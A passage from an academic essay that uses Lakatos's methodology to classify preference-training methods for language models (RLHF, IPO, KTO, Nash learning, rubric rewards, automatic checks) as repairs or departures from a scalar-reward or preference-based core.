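| Nash learning | Kept | Dropped | Dropped | Kept |
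| Rubric rewards | Dropped | Kept | Dropped | One rubric serves everyone |
| Automatic checks | Dropped | Kept | Dropped | Not needed for matters of fact |

Defining the hard core as the whole likelihood is too strict to be useful. Every method in the table would then count as abandoning it, including the one that only changes the curve, and even a barely noticeable change in the predicted choices would mean the end of a research programme.

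It is more useful to call a change a repair if it replaces only the link between scores and choices, and a departure if it drops the scalar reward or the comparisons. A departure is deep if the dropped part belongs to the core and shallow otherwise, so its depth depends on which candidate for the core we choose.

| Method | Result of the test | Does a scalar-reward core survive? | Does a preference core survive? |
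|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with Thurstone's normal curve | Repair | Yes | Yes |
| IPO | Repair | Yes, as a training target | Yes |
| KTO | Departure | Yes | Yes |
| Nash learning | Departure | No | Yes |
| Rubric rewards | Departure | Yes | Depends on the source of the criteria |
| Automatic checks | Departure | Yes | No, where correctness is the aim |

Nash learning gives up the scalar reward to represent people's preferences more completely, so a preferentist could welcome it. Automatic checks keep the simplest possible scalar reward, 1 or 0, but don't base it on preferences. A correct proof earns a 1 even if every judge would have preferred a different answer.

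KTO departs only slightly from either candidate for the hard core, because a label of "good" or "bad" still records what a person wants and training still uses one number per response. Rubrics are harder to classify. A rubric is another way of measuring preferences if a developer chooses the criteria to predict what users will like. But if the people affected negotiate the criteria as standards for an assistant, the rubric is close to the alternative that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose.

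By Lakatos's standard, a successful replacement should predict more than the theory it replaces. Einstein's theory explained what Newton's had explained and also ruled out events that earlier theories allowed. A network that can represent any set of choice probabilities rules out no pattern of choices, so a closer fit to the judges' choices is not by itself an advance. A mixture of consistent orderings does rule out some patterns. In tests by Chawla and colleagues, a version of it sometimes predicted language models' choices better than single scores did. If it also predicted human choices between unseen pairs of responses better, that would be a stronger reason to abandon the scalar reward than cycles alone.

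### Cases the test leaves undecided

Under the test, IPO counts as a repair only if "scalar reward" means the number that training maximises, rather than an explanation of how judges choose. But Nash-MD also gives each response a number at every update, so Nash learning counts as a departure only if a scalar reward must stay the same when the opponent changes.

Some methods also abandon the scalar reward gradually. The best training schedule for Huang and colleagues' hybrid model began with purely score-based preferences and moved away from them in later rounds. No particular weight separates keeping the scalar reward from abandoning it.

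The test does not cover pooling. Fitting separate scores for each type of judge looks like a repair, because it keeps a scalar reward within each type. But a policy that serves everyone must still combine the types, and the fourth thesis of preferentism concerns this step. Giving each user a separate policy would avoid the step and keep the aim of satisfying individual preferences.

Converting one kind of data into another makes it even harder to tell whether a developer has abandoned the Bradley–Terry model. A developer can turn rubric scores into pairs and train on them with DPO, which restores the Bradley–Terry loss even though no judge compared two responses. They can also split existing comparisons into good and bad examples for KTO. Looking only at the loss would misclassify both cases.

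Developers can stop using a method without rejecting its assumptions. Lakatos observed that scientists often shelve a struggling programme and join another that offers easier successes, and he did not regard the shelved programme as refuted. He also noted that rival programmes usually begin with different problems. Newton's early theory of light dealt with refraction and Huygens's with interference, and they came into conflict only as each expanded. Similarly, automatic checks began with mathematics and code, whereas preference training deals with qualities such as tone and helpfulness. A company that spends more on checkable tasks has not rejected preferences as a guide to tone. With rubrics, the two approaches do compete, because developers can use rubrics to reward the same qualities that judges previously assessed by comparison.
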